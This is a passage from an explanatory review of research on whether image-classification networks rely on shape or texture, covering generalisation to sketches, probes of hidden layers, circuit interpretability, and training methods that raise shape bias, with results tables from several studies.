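Adding other media to the training data helped networks classify sketches, mostly because of clip art and paintings. Infographics and quick drawings contributed little, and none of the additions helped with paintings. More variety therefore helps only if the added media resemble the one being tested.

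### Learning a medium from other objects

Training a network on sketches of some objects and testing it on sketches of others is the quickest way to tell whether its errors come from unfamiliar image statistics or from gaps in the training data. Wu and colleagues ran this kind of test with Instagram filters instead of sketches, and their correction module worked nearly as well on new classes as on those it was trained on. Kempf and colleagues added sketches of the other 330 DomainNet classes to the training data, but accuracy on sketches of the 15 held-out classes was 19.2%, no better than after training on photographs alone.

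Much of this failure comes from a bias in the training sketches. They showed 330 of the 345 classes the model could choose from and none of the other 15, so the model could learn that every sketch belongs to one of the 330. Kempf and colleagues tested this by replacing those sketches with sketches of ImageNet classes that were not among the 345, and accuracy rose to 27.1%. It reached 36.9% when they also added pictures in the other four media, including pictures of the 15 held-out classes.

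| Training pictures | Accuracy on sketches of the held-out classes |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5% |
| Plus sketches of 330 other possible answers | 19.2% |
| Plus sketches of classes that are not possible answers | 27.1% |
| The same, plus four other media | 36.9% |
| Four other media and sketches of every class | 44.3% |

The model therefore achieved about 70% of the improvement from 19.5% to 44.3% without training on sketches of lions or any other held-out class, so a lack of examples of each class can't fully explain the errors. Networks can learn something general about sketches, but they need much more help than with photo filters.

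Even this much variety in training did not enable the model to recognize quick drawings of classes it had not seen in that form. After training on all the other media and on quick drawings of the other 330 classes, its accuracy was about 50% on quick drawings of those 330 classes and under 2% on the rest. It had learned each doodle as a separate pattern without connecting it to the object in the photographs. Removing the medium from the captions did not help, and Kempf and colleagues attribute the failure to quick drawings sharing few internal features with other media.

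Having similar pictures in the training set does not guarantee success either. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, took a CLIP model, trained it further on some media and tested it on another. For each test picture they found the most similar picture in the original training data, and this similarity was a weak predictor of whether the model got the answer right. A much better predictor was how closely the original CLIP had matched the picture to its label. CLIP represents the picture and the words as two lists of numbers, $f_I$ and $f_T$, and

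$$\text{alignment} = \frac{f_I\cdot f_T}{\lVert f_I\rVert\,\lVert f_T\rVert}$$

Accuracy was close to zero for the pictures with the lowest alignment and nearly perfect for those with the highest. This is partly to be expected, since CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its alignment with each class name. Less predictably, further training on other media did little for the pictures that CLIP had matched badly to begin with.

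### Missing data or missing structure

These results support the training-data explanation, but they are compatible with the claim that networks fail to learn the structure of objects. A lack of drawings in training explains why ResNet-50 fails on drawings and why CLIP does better, but not why the networks needed drawings. A network that had learned from photographs how the parts of a lion fit together should need little more than practice at finding those parts in lines or stone.

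The number of renditions a model needs in training therefore helps show what it has already learned from photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy, as expected if models learn something about structure from photographs. They also found that a few renditions raised accuracy more than a much larger number of extra photographs. Kempf and colleagues gradually added pictures of the held-out classes in the test medium to the training data, and accuracy rose roughly linearly for most media. If the models had already learned to recognize the objects and only had to adapt to the medium, the first few pictures should have brought most of the gain.

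People are an awkward standard for comparison because they have seen depictions all their lives. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Biederman and Ju in which people recognised line drawings as quickly and accurately as photographs, but the participants had grown up with picture books. Still, a child who looked at 100 depictions a day would see only about 365,000 in ten years, while the random sample of LAION contained an estimated 4.5 to 8 million. The comparison is loose because the child also handles the real objects, sees them from all sides and hears adults name them.

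Chimpanzees provide a partial test of whether recognising drawings depends on exposure to pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies in which chimpanzees recognised objects in line drawings. Chimpanzees have no tradition of making pictures, so they are unlikely to have learned this by growing up with them, although those in laboratories may see many pictures during experiments. If they need little practice, their vision must already extract the contours of objects from real scenes. The model that scored 0.8% on quick drawings was trained on colour photographs of the same 15 kinds of object, but did not learn to extract contours in a form it could use to recognise the drawings.

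## What the hidden layers encode about shape

A network's errors show which information affected its answers, but the hidden layers between the pixels and the class scores may also hold information that never affects an answer. For example, ResNet-50 could compute the outline of a cat with elephant skin and still answer "elephant". A layer encodes a property of the picture if some procedure can recover it from the layer's values. The network uses that property if changing it inside the layer would change the answer.

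Suppose a layer holds only two values. The first follows the texture and ranges from −10 to 10, and the second follows the outline and ranges from −1 to 1. A class score that adds the two depends mostly on the texture, and a score that gives the second value a weight of zero doesn't depend on the outline. In both cases the layer encodes the outline perfectly, because it can be read from the second value.

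### Decoding shape and texture

Layers in real networks mix many properties across thousands of values, so researchers train a decoder to separate them. They freeze the network, record one layer's values for many pictures, and fit a linear classifier, the decoder, to predict a category from those values. If the decoder does well on new pictures, the layer encodes the category in a form that weighted sums can extract.

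Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied this method to 1,200 cue-conflict pictures. They trained one decoder to classify shape and another to classify texture, each with 16 categories, so chance accuracy was 6.25%.

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, decoded from the convolutional layers | 77.9% | 65.6% |
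| AlexNet, its own answers | 19.3% | 32.1% |
| ResNet-50, decoded from the final grid | 66.2% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, its own answers | 16.3% | 41.1% |

Both networks therefore encode far more about shape than their answers show. The table overstates the gap, though, because a network's single answer per picture can match the shape or the texture but not both, while each decoder has to identify only one of them. The decoders were also trained on stylised pictures, and the networks were not.

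The decoders' shape test may also have been easy. In the paper's other experiments with these pictures, the test set held out one of the ten photographs of each object category and one of the three pictures of each texture. The reported sizes imply that about three quarters of the test pictures showed an object photograph that also appeared in training with a different texture. If the decoders used the same split, much of their success came from recognising outlines they had been trained on, which is easier than recognising the category of a new outline.

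Shape becomes harder to decode in the late layers of both AlexNet and ResNet-50. In AlexNet, shape is easier to decode than texture throughout the convolutional layers. In the fully connected layers that follow, where every unit receives input from all positions, decoding accuracy falls for shape and rises for texture. In ResNet-50, accuracy for shape falls at global average pooling. This step has no weights, so it can't have learned to remove shape. It averages each of 2,048 channels over 49 positions, which reduces 100,352 values to 2,048 and discards information about position. The shape decoder had evidently relied on some of that information.

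This also weakens the evidence from the final grid. A decoder with a separate weight for each position can assemble an outline from local pieces, even if no unit in the network has assembled it.

Hermann and colleagues also tried a method that can't reweight the values. For each cue-conflict picture, they found the five others with the most similar values in a newer version of ResNet-50, leaving out pictures made from the same object photograph or texture. The five then voted, and the vote went to pictures that shared only the texture in 60.5% of cases and only the shape in 4.3%. This layer does encode shape, but its values differ much more with texture, as in the example with two values. AlexNet's last convolutional layer was more balanced, with 12.6% for texture only and 10.2% for shape only, and most votes went to pictures that shared neither.

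### Untrained networks and redundant cues

Even a network with random weights can yield a high decoding score. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, drew large letters made of many copies of a small letter, and treated the large letter as the shape and the small one as the texture. Decoders applied to the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified each letter with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. For an untrained ResNet-50, accuracy was about 25%. Random filters preserve much of the image, so a decoding score shows what training added only when compared with the score from an untrained network.

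Hermann and Lampinen then asked what a network keeps when two cues predict the label equally well. They drew ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, and trained networks on sets in which two of these features always matched, so that, for example, every triangle was red. Colour remained much easier to decode than shape when those two matched, and shape remained much easier to decode than texture when they were the matching pair. In AlexNet, training sometimes made the less decodable cue harder to decode than it had been before, even though that cue predicted the label perfectly.

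The untrained networks showed the same order of colour, shape and texture, which suggests that training strengthens whichever useful cue is easiest to extract at the start. Shape ranked above texture here, whereas ImageNet networks favour texture in cue-conflict pictures. But these shapes were flat figures of one size, rotated by at most 45 degrees. Outlines vary much more in photographs, so texture may be the easier cue there.

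A network can even rely more on an easy cue than on a more reliable one. In a test without pictures, Hermann and Lampinen gave a small network strings of 32 ones and zeros that contained two cues. A weighted sum could extract the easy cue. The hard cue followed the exclusive-or rule, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, so neither input alone is predictive. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy cue even when that cue matched the label only 80% of the time.

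Decoders could recover the easy cue even when it was useless, but they could recover the hard cue reliably only when the network was using it. If this carries over to vision, a network that doesn't use the arrangement of parts may not encode it either. The arrangement of parts in a visual anagram resembles the hard cue, because you can't tell from any single piece whether the picture shows a wolf or an elephant. The comparison is loose, since the decoded network had no convolutions and only 256 training examples.

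### Counting shape and texture units

Decoding tests a whole layer at once. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, tried to estimate how many units in a layer respond to each property. They redrew photographs in five textures and formed two kinds of pair. A shape pair is the same photograph in two textures, and a texture pair is two photographs of different objects in one texture. If a unit responds to shape, its values $z_i^a$ and $z_i^b$ for the two members of a shape pair should rise and fall together over many pairs:

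$$\rho_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z_i^a, z_i^b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_i^a)\,\mathrm{Var}(z_i^b)}}$$

The correlations over all units give one score for shape and another for texture. A softmax over these two scores and a fixed baseline divides the layer's units among shape, texture and everything else. In the last stage of ResNet-50, this assigns 349 of the 2,048 units to shape and 692 to texture.

I would not take the figure of 349 shape units in ResNet-50 literally. BagNet-9 classifies patches 9 pixels wide and has no access to an object's outline, yet the same method assigns it 276 shape units and 841 texture units. The method uses a softmax, which never gives zero, and the two images in a shape pair also share small contours and the position of every part. ResNet-50 has 73 more shape units than BagNet-9, and this difference is a better guide to what its wide receptive fields contribute. Islam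 and colleagues warn that the absolute numbers depend on the settings they chose, and an older counting method gives 499 texture units where theirs gives 692.

Comparisons between layers and networks are more reliable. In AlexNet, the estimated share of shape units rises slightly through the convolutional layers to 21.7% and then falls to 18.0% in the fully connected ones, while the texture share rises from 23.8% to 30.6%. This agrees with the decoding results, although the two methods are very different. A ResNet-50 trained only on stylised pictures has 536 shape units and 477 texture units in its last stage, but its first three stages are almost the same as those of the ordinary network.

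### Reading outlines from the layers

Islam and colleagues also tested whether the layers encode where an object ends. They froze ResNet-50 and trained a small read-out of one or three convolutional layers to mark which pixels belong to any object. A second read-out had to name the class at each pixel. The score is the overlap between the marked region $A$ and the true region $B$, averaged over the possible labels:

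$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Marking 80 of an object's 100 pixels and 20 pixels outside it would score 80/120, or 67%, for that object.

With three layers, the read-out scored 79.8% for outlines, compared with 82.2% when Islam and colleagues trained the whole network for the task. A frozen network with random weights scored 58.0%. ImageNet training therefore provided about nine tenths of the improvement over random weights that training for the task did, although its labels don't give an object's location. Most of this gain came early in training, since an ImageNet network reached 97% of its final outline score after 10 of 90 passes through the training set.

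The next table combines the unit estimates for ResNet-50 with the scores of one-layer read-outs.

| Stage | Shape units | Texture units | Outline score | Class-per-pixel score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 42.2% | 44.7% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 40.2% | 52.7% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 39.5% | 59.6% | 10.9% |
| 4 | 15.3% | 37.9% | 70.8% | 33.9% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 33.8% | 70.6% | 50.9% |

An object's outline can be recovered from earlier stages of the network than its class can. Reading stages 2 to 5 together raised the outline score to 77.3%, so the early stages contain details of the outline that the last stage lacks, partly because their grids are finer.

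A read-out could score well on outlines in photographs even if the network didn't represent shape. For example, it could find the outline of a cat by marking every position with fur. When Islam and colleagues applied the read-outs to stylised photographs, which have the same texture inside and outside the object, the outline score fell from at least 70.6% to 45.7%, and the class score from at least 50.9% to 8.5%. Some of the drop may have come from the unfamiliar style, because the read-outs had apparently trained only on ordinary photographs. But the drop suggests that much of the outline information came from differences between surfaces.

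Removing units tests which ones an added read-out uses, and these may differ from the ones ResNet-50's own classifier uses. The class-per-pixel score fell from 50.9% to 38.0% without the 300 units most specific to shape, to 37.6% without the top 300 texture units, and to 40.0% without the top 300 from a third group containing the remaining units. Islam and colleagues conclude that shape and texture matter most, but the differences are small, and for outlines the third group mattered more than the texture units. This is weak evidence that the network keeps shape and texture in separate units.

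### How the weights form a curve detector

A more laborious method is to follow the weights from one unit to the next and work out what each unit computes. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues did this for parts of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) in *Zoom In* (2020). They call a group of units and the weights between them a circuit.

Their simplest example is a set of units in an early layer that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each responding most strongly to one orientation. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects each unit to units in the previous layer that respond to smaller pieces of curve. The weights for pieces with a similar orientation are positive along an arc and negative or near zero elsewhere. Pieces with the opposite orientation lower the unit's response at every point along the arc.

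An invented 3-by-3 grid shows why the arrangement matters. Let $W$ hold the weights, and let $A$ and $B$ mark where an earlier unit detects a piece of curve:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&-1&1\\-1&-1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 3 for $A$ and −3 for $B$. The network replaces the −3 with zero, so the curve detector responds only to $A$, the arc. An average over positions would be the same for both, because each contains three pieces of curve.

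*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) tested these units with drawn arcs. Some arcs raised a unit's response to 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet, and colour, brightness and filling made little difference. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues then set the weights of a small network by hand, following the method they had traced in the original. The 2021 network's units responded to drawn curves much as the originals do, which is strong evidence that the researchers had understood the circuit.

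GoogLeNet therefore detects drawn curves well at this depth, and its failures on line drawings probably arise mostly in later layers. But changes in orientation or curvature too small for a person to notice could shift the detectors' response by several standard deviations. This sensitivity may help explain why a sawtooth edge stopped VGG-19 from recognising silhouettes, since Olah and colleagues found similar curve detectors in that network.

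### Windows above wheels

Curves are local shapes, but an object's structure also includes how its parts fit together. Olah and colleagues found a unit in a later layer that responds to cars. Its weights are positive for windows in the upper part of its receptive field and for wheels in the lower part.

The constant determines how strictly such a unit requires this layout. Suppose that windows at the top add 2, wheels at the bottom add 2, and the constant is −3. The unit outputs 1 when both are in place, and 0 when one is missing or they are swapped. With a constant of −1, the unit would output 1 for wheels alone and behave more like a detector for separate parts.

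Either way, the weights encode where a car's parts lie as well as which parts it has, but they leave out much of its structure. A weighted sum of this kind doesn't require the wheels and windows to belong to the same car, or the car to have the right number of wheels. Testing the unit on cars with rearranged parts would show how much rearrangement it tolerates.

The same network has a more elaborate circuit for dogs. One set of units responds to heads that face left and another to heads that face right, and each set inhibits the other. A later unit responds to both. Units for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side. This surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could more easily have detected a dog's head in any direction by looking for a jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

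These circuits are hard to reconcile with the claim that networks encode only texture. They fit better with Farahat and colleagues' finding that convolutional networks learn arrangements up to an intermediate scale. But they are a few hand-picked examples from a large network, so they don't show how common such units are. ImageNet's many dog breeds also make detailed dog detectors unusually useful for the training task.

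### What a unit's strongest images leave out

Researchers often identify what a unit detects by finding the images that excite it most, either by searching a photograph collection or by adjusting an image's pixels to raise the unit's response. With a photograph search, they can confuse a feature with the objects that contain it. Many of the photographs that most excite one of GoogLeNet's curve detectors show clocks, so researchers could easily mistake it for a clock detector. Drawn arcs excite the unit without any clock in the image, which shows that it detects curves.

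This unit responds in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. To find out what triggers the weaker responses, Nick Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the unit had responded to each. Cammarata and colleagues then multiplied each response level $a$ by how often it occurs, $p(a)$, to estimate its contribution to the unit's average output. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that output. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and noise, and some of the other images did contain faint curves. Still, the unit would have seemed much more selective for curves if they had looked only at the images that produced the strongest responses.

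Other units respond to several unrelated things. One unit in GoogLeNet responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. After the layer with the car detector, the network spreads its response to cars over several units that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues suggest that this saves units, since cars and dogs rarely appear together. A property may therefore have no unit of its own, so counting the units for it can be misleading.

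A sparse autoencoder is one way to separate such mixtures. It is a small network that turns a layer's values $a$ into a longer list of features $c$ and then rebuilds the values as $\hat a$. Training minimises

$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert c\rVert_1$$

where the second term keeps most features at zero for any one picture. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to GoogLeNet's early layers and found additional curve detectors for orientations that no single unit covers. It also split some of the mixed units into simpler features.

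### CLIP units for photographs, drawings and words

CLIP classifies drawings far better than ImageNet networks do, and some of its units respond to the same subject in several media. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes a unit near the end of a CLIP model with a ResNet encoder. It responds to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comics and drawings of Spider-Man, and to the written word "spider". OpenAI compares it to a cell in the human brain that responds to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. A GoogLeNet unit for human faces, by contrast, hardly responds to drawn faces.

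This unit can't be a detector for the shape of a spider, because it also responds to the written word, which looks nothing like one. It more likely combines the outputs of separate detectors for photographs, drawings and text, which training joined because all three appear with similar captions. The unit is good evidence that CLIP links these media near its output, but not of whether CLIP recognises a drawn spider through features it learned from photographs or separate ones it learned from drawings.

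### Features and circuits shared between media

Kempf and colleagues looked for such sharing in the CLIP models they had trained on controlled mixtures of media. They used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from CLIP's final representation of each picture, then compared the most important features for each class across media. Adding four other media to a training set of mostly photographs raised the overlap by 7.1 percentage points for clip art and 4.1 for sketches, and accuracy on both also rose.

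Quick drawings, or doodles, showed a different pattern. When half of the training captions named the medium, the model placed doodles far from all other pictures. When no caption named it, the model placed doodles close to other pictures but still failed on doodles of the held-out classes. Closeness in the final layer was evidently not enough, so Kempf and colleagues examined the earlier layers.

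For each class in each medium, they estimated how much the class score would change if they set a unit to zero:

$$\text{effect of unit } i = s_c(a_i = 0) - s_c(a_i)$$

This measures what the network uses, which decoding does not. They kept the 10% of units with the largest effects in each layer, linked each to the three earlier units that affected it most, and compared the resulting circuits between media. A score of 1 would mean identical circuits. The last column of the table gives accuracy on held-out classes divided by accuracy after training on those classes in the same medium.

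| Medium | Average similarity to circuits for other media | Share of attainable accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 0.281 | 75% |
| Sketches | 0.273 | 63% |
| Paintings | 0.266 | 83% |
| Infographics | 0.246 | 68% |
| Quick drawings | 0.218 | 3% |

Compared with other media, quick drawings have the least similar circuits, the fewest shared important units and by far the worst accuracy on new classes. Kempf and colleagues conclude that a model can recognise a class in a new medium only if it shares enough features and circuits between media.

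The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Among the other four media, similarity doesn't predict the share of attainable accuracy, so the conclusion rests mainly on quick drawings. The two columns also come from models with different captions. Kempf and colleagues compared the layers' values directly, and quick drawings again differed from the other media. However, Hermann and Lampinen found that a single easy feature can dominate that kind of comparison.

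It is also unclear whether separate circuits prevent the model from recognising a doodle of a lion or just reflect how little a doodle has in common with a photograph. To help settle this, researchers could train a model to use the same units for doodles and photographs of some classes, then test it on doodles of other classes.

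## Whether training for shape removes the errors

Decoders can extract an object's shape from the layers of a network that classifies by texture, so it should be possible to make the network rely more on shape. If reliance on texture causes the errors on drawings, filtered photographs and small objects, relying more on shape should reduce them. Some training methods do raise shape bias and reduce some of these errors. But these methods also train the network on more varied pictures, which could itself reduce the errors.

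### Training on stylised photographs

Geirhos and colleagues, who introduced the cue-conflict test, also made Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which every photograph takes on the style of a painting. For each photograph, a program picks one of 79,434 paintings at random and passes both pictures through a convolutional network. In every channel, it then replaces the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the photograph's values $F$ with those of the painting:

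$$F' = \sigma_{\text{painting}}\,\frac{F-\mu_{\text{photo}}}{\sigma_{\text{photo}}}+\mu_{\text{painting}}$$

A second network turns the new values back into a picture. In a picture of a lemur, the outline remains, but brush strokes replace the fur. The painting is unrelated to the label, so relying on the new texture doesn't help the classifier during training.

BagNet-9, which uses only 9-pixel patches, provides a check that stylising photographs removes their useful texture. Its top-5 accuracy was 70.0% when trained and tested on ordinary photographs, and 10.0% when trained and tested on stylised ones. ResNet-50's fell only from 92.9% to 79.0%. But BagNet-33, which uses 33-pixel patches, still reached 48.9% on the stylised pictures. Stylised pictures therefore keep many useful local shapes, and a network can learn a good deal from these shapes without learning whole outlines.

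Training on stylised pictures alone raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. Geirhos and colleagues also trained one version on stylised and ordinary photographs together, and gave another the same training followed by more on ordinary photographs. They built an object detector from each version and scored it from 0 to 100 on how well it located and named objects in everyday photographs. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), Gavrikov and Keuper tested the same networks on renditions and on the altered photographs of ImageNet-C.

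| Training pictures | ImageNet | Object detection | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 70.7 | 41.1% | 36.2% | 24.1% |
| Stylised | 60.2% | 70.6 | 39.8% | 40.2% | 30.1% |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 46.9% | 41.6% | 29.7% |
| Both, then ordinary | 76.7% | 75.1 | 43.6% | 38.9% | 26.9% |

Training on both kinds of picture improved accuracy on renditions by 5 to 6 points, as the texture explanation predicts. The gain closed only about a tenth of the accuracy gap between renditions and photographs.

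The other columns fit the texture explanation less well. The network trained only on stylised pictures has a very high shape bias, yet it did no better at object detection and slightly worse on ImageNet-C. Part of the reason is that its training included few ordinary surfaces and it was worse at classifying photographs in general. But reliance on texture doesn't explain how its results varied between alterations. Its corruption error (its errors as a percentage of AlexNet's) fell from 71.4% to 63.6% for contrast changes but rose from 74.7% to 88.8% for defocus blur. A network that had switched from texture to shape should have classified blurred images better. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the paintings contain a lot of fine detail and that the network came to rely on sharp edges.

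### Edges without style

Stylisation shifts the means and standard deviations of a network's channels, and so do photo filters. Training on thousands of painting styles could therefore make a network more robust by teaching it to ignore such shifts, even if its higher shape bias contributed nothing.

In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the two effects using photographs from 20 ImageNet classes. They made edge maps, which reduce each photograph to lines, removing its texture without adding a style. They then added a painting's style to the lines to make stylised edge maps, and averaged each of these with the original photograph to make superpositions, which restore the texture.

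They trained a ResNet-18 first on one kind of altered picture and then on a mixture that included ordinary photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary photographs. The table shows how the networks classified 100 cue-conflict pictures, the resulting shape bias, and their average accuracy on the 15 alterations of ImageNet-C.

| Training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Altered photographs |
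|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Superpositions | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on altered photographs. Training on superpositions gave the best accuracy, with fewer shape answers than any other altered set. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the varied styles make the network robust and that the higher shape bias is a by-product. Styles taken from other photographs worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings.

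The result also held for ResNet-50, for two other designs and for a larger set of 200 classes. On that set, training first on edge maps and then on stylised photographs raised the number of shape answers from 273 to 337 out of 880, but lowered accuracy on altered photographs from 52.4% to 47.7%.

Mummadi and colleagues rank the networks by their number of shape answers, which puts the network trained on edge maps above the one trained on stylised photographs. The usual ratio reverses that order. By either measure, the edge-map network relies on shape far more than the ordinary one. But it is no better on altered photographs overall, so a higher shape bias is not enough to make a network robust.

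Shape may still help, since every network in the experiment that improved on altered photographs also gave more shape answers than the ordinary network. Edge maps also teach a particular kind of shape, made of thin, crisp lines. The edge-map network did better than the ordinary one on speckle noise (67.8% versus 61.3%) but worse on frost (61.0% versus 66.6%). A network that had learned solid forms might behave differently.

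Training a network on stylised photographs raised its accuracy on edge maps from 18.5% to 48.6%, although it had not been trained on any edge maps. This agrees with the gains on ImageNet-Sketch, so the case against shape training as a remedy is stronger for altered photographs than for renditions such as sketches.

Very small changes to a network can have similar effects. Mummadi and colleagues froze the filters of a network trained on ordinary photographs and adjusted only the scale and shift in its normalisation layers. Doing this with blurred pictures raised accuracy under Gaussian blur from 43.0% to 77.3%, and doing it with stylised pictures raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. The filters had not changed, so the network must already have had features that respond to shape and features that survive blur, but gave them little weight.

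### Forty-eight versions of ResNet-50

Gavrikov and Keuper asked whether a network's shape bias predicts how well it classifies unfamiliar pictures. They used 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training, because earlier comparisons had often mixed networks of different designs. None of the 48 had trained on any pictures from outside ImageNet.

Among the 48 copies of the network, those with a higher shape bias were generally less accurate on ordinary photographs. Gavrikov and Keuper classed 15 of them as adversarially trained, meaning trained on pictures with small changes calculated to mislead the network. Among the other 33, shape bias correlated with accuracy on only one group of tests, which consisted of ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and stylised photographs. That correlation was moderate, and networks trained on pictures similar to the stylised photographs have an advantage on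 them.

The relationship is loose, as individual networks show. AugMix, one of the methods in the table, mixes several altered copies of each photograph. DeepAugment distorts photographs by passing them through image-to-image networks.

| ResNet-50 training | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21% | 76.2% | 41.1% | 36.2% | 24.1% |
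| Modern | 17% | 80.3% | 50.0% | 41.6% | 28.4% |
| Strong adversarial | 72% | 54.5% | 28.8% | 34.8% | 18.6% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 52% | 75.8% | 59.5% | 46.8% | 32.6% |

Modern training improved accuracy on every test, although shape bias fell slightly. Adversarial training more than tripled shape bias but lowered accuracy on all of them. DeepAugment with AugMix raised shape bias and gave the best results on renditions and altered photographs, so a comparison that included only this method would make shape bias look like the cause of the better results.

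Gavrikov and Keuper also examined how much each network relies on coarse or fine detail, and the width of the range of detail sizes at which added noise makes recognition fail. Neither measure predicted results on all the tests. Networks with some ability to classify pictures from fine detail alone, which people can hardly do, even tended to do better on everything except adversarial pictures. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that no single bias explains generalisation, but they leave open the possibility that shape bias helps in combination with something else.

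Two of the 48 networks allow a closer comparison, because both were trained on pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. The one trained to name the shape scored 47.6% on ImageNet-C and 40.6% on ImageNet-R. The one trained to name the texture scored 41.8% and 36.8%, about the same as after standard training. This difference does not settle whether learning shape helped, because only the network trained to name the shape could also learn to ignore style. Both saw varied styles, but these can teach a network to ignore style only if the label stays the same when the style changes. The shape biases of the two networks were also close, at 28% and 20%.

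A higher shape bias also may not mean that a network recognises shapes better. Kim and colleagues tested 32 versions of ResNet-50 on their benchmark, which shows shape and texture in separate pictures. Training on stylised pictures or with several kinds of distortion still increased the preference for shape, but adversarial training had no significant effect on it. The 72% in the table may therefore reflect worse recognition of textures, not better recognition of shapes. Versions that were more sensitive to both shape and texture were also more accurate on ordinary photographs, which suggests that making a network ignore texture is a poor aim in itself.

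### Cropping, colour distortion and blur

Simpler changes in training also affect shape bias. Hermann and colleagues suspected that random cropping encourages reliance on texture, because a crop often cuts through a large object's outline but still contains much of its surface. When they trained ResNet-50 on central crops instead, its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%. Three other network designs changed in the same direction.

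They then altered half of the training pictures in ways that resemble natural variation in lighting and focus. Each alteration raised ResNet-50's shape bias when used alone: Gaussian blur to 25.2%, colour distortion to 25.8% and Gaussian noise to 30.7%. In the next table, each row adds a change to those above it.

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
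| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Gaussian blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Alterations in 75% of pictures | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The shape-bias ratio rose both because the network named the shape more often and because it named the texture less often. Between the first and last rows, the share of cue-conflict pictures in which it named the shape rose from 11.7% to 38.3%, and the share in which it named the texture fell from 48.4% to 23.3%.

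But accuracy on sketches did not rise in step with shape bias. Colour distortion accounted for 5.7 of the 8.1 points gained on sketches but raised shape bias only slightly. Between the fourth and last rows, shape bias rose by another 26 points, but accuracy on sketches rose by less than one. Since the sketches are black and white, colour distortion may have helped mainly by making the network less dependent on normal colours.

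Hermann and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 to tell which way up a photograph was, instead of to predict labels. Its shape bias was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for a ResNet-50 trained on labels. A texture that looks the same from every direction doesn't help with the orientation task. But the network's features gave an accuracy of only 44.4% in ordinary classification, compared with 75.8% for the network trained on labels.

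SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same photograph, produced a shape bias of 37.0%. A network trained to predict labels from photographs altered in the same ways reached 40.4%, so SimCLR's advantage probably came from the alterations rather than its objective. Another objective that also gives altered copies similar features, but alters them only by cropping and removing colour, lowered shape bias to 14.4%.

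### Changes inside the network

In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) changed how a trained network pools its features rather than changing the pictures. The max-pooling layer of ResNeXt-50 keeps the largest of the nine values in each 3-by-3 window. They spread the nine positions over a 5-by-5 window by leaving a gap of one position between neighbours, which widens the receptive fields of later layers without adding weights. They kept the filters fixed and trained only the last layer on each of six small datasets.

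The table also includes an earlier method, which spreads out the positions of the filters themselves and retrains the whole network on ImageNet before training the last layer on the new task.

| Test pictures | Ordinary network | Wider pooling | Wider filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5% | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| Silhouettes | 92.9% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Anime faces | 70.8% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| Traffic signs | 84.7% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
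| Textures | 46.6% | 42.9% | 46.8% |
| Dog breeds | 71.5% | 58.7% | 45.0% |

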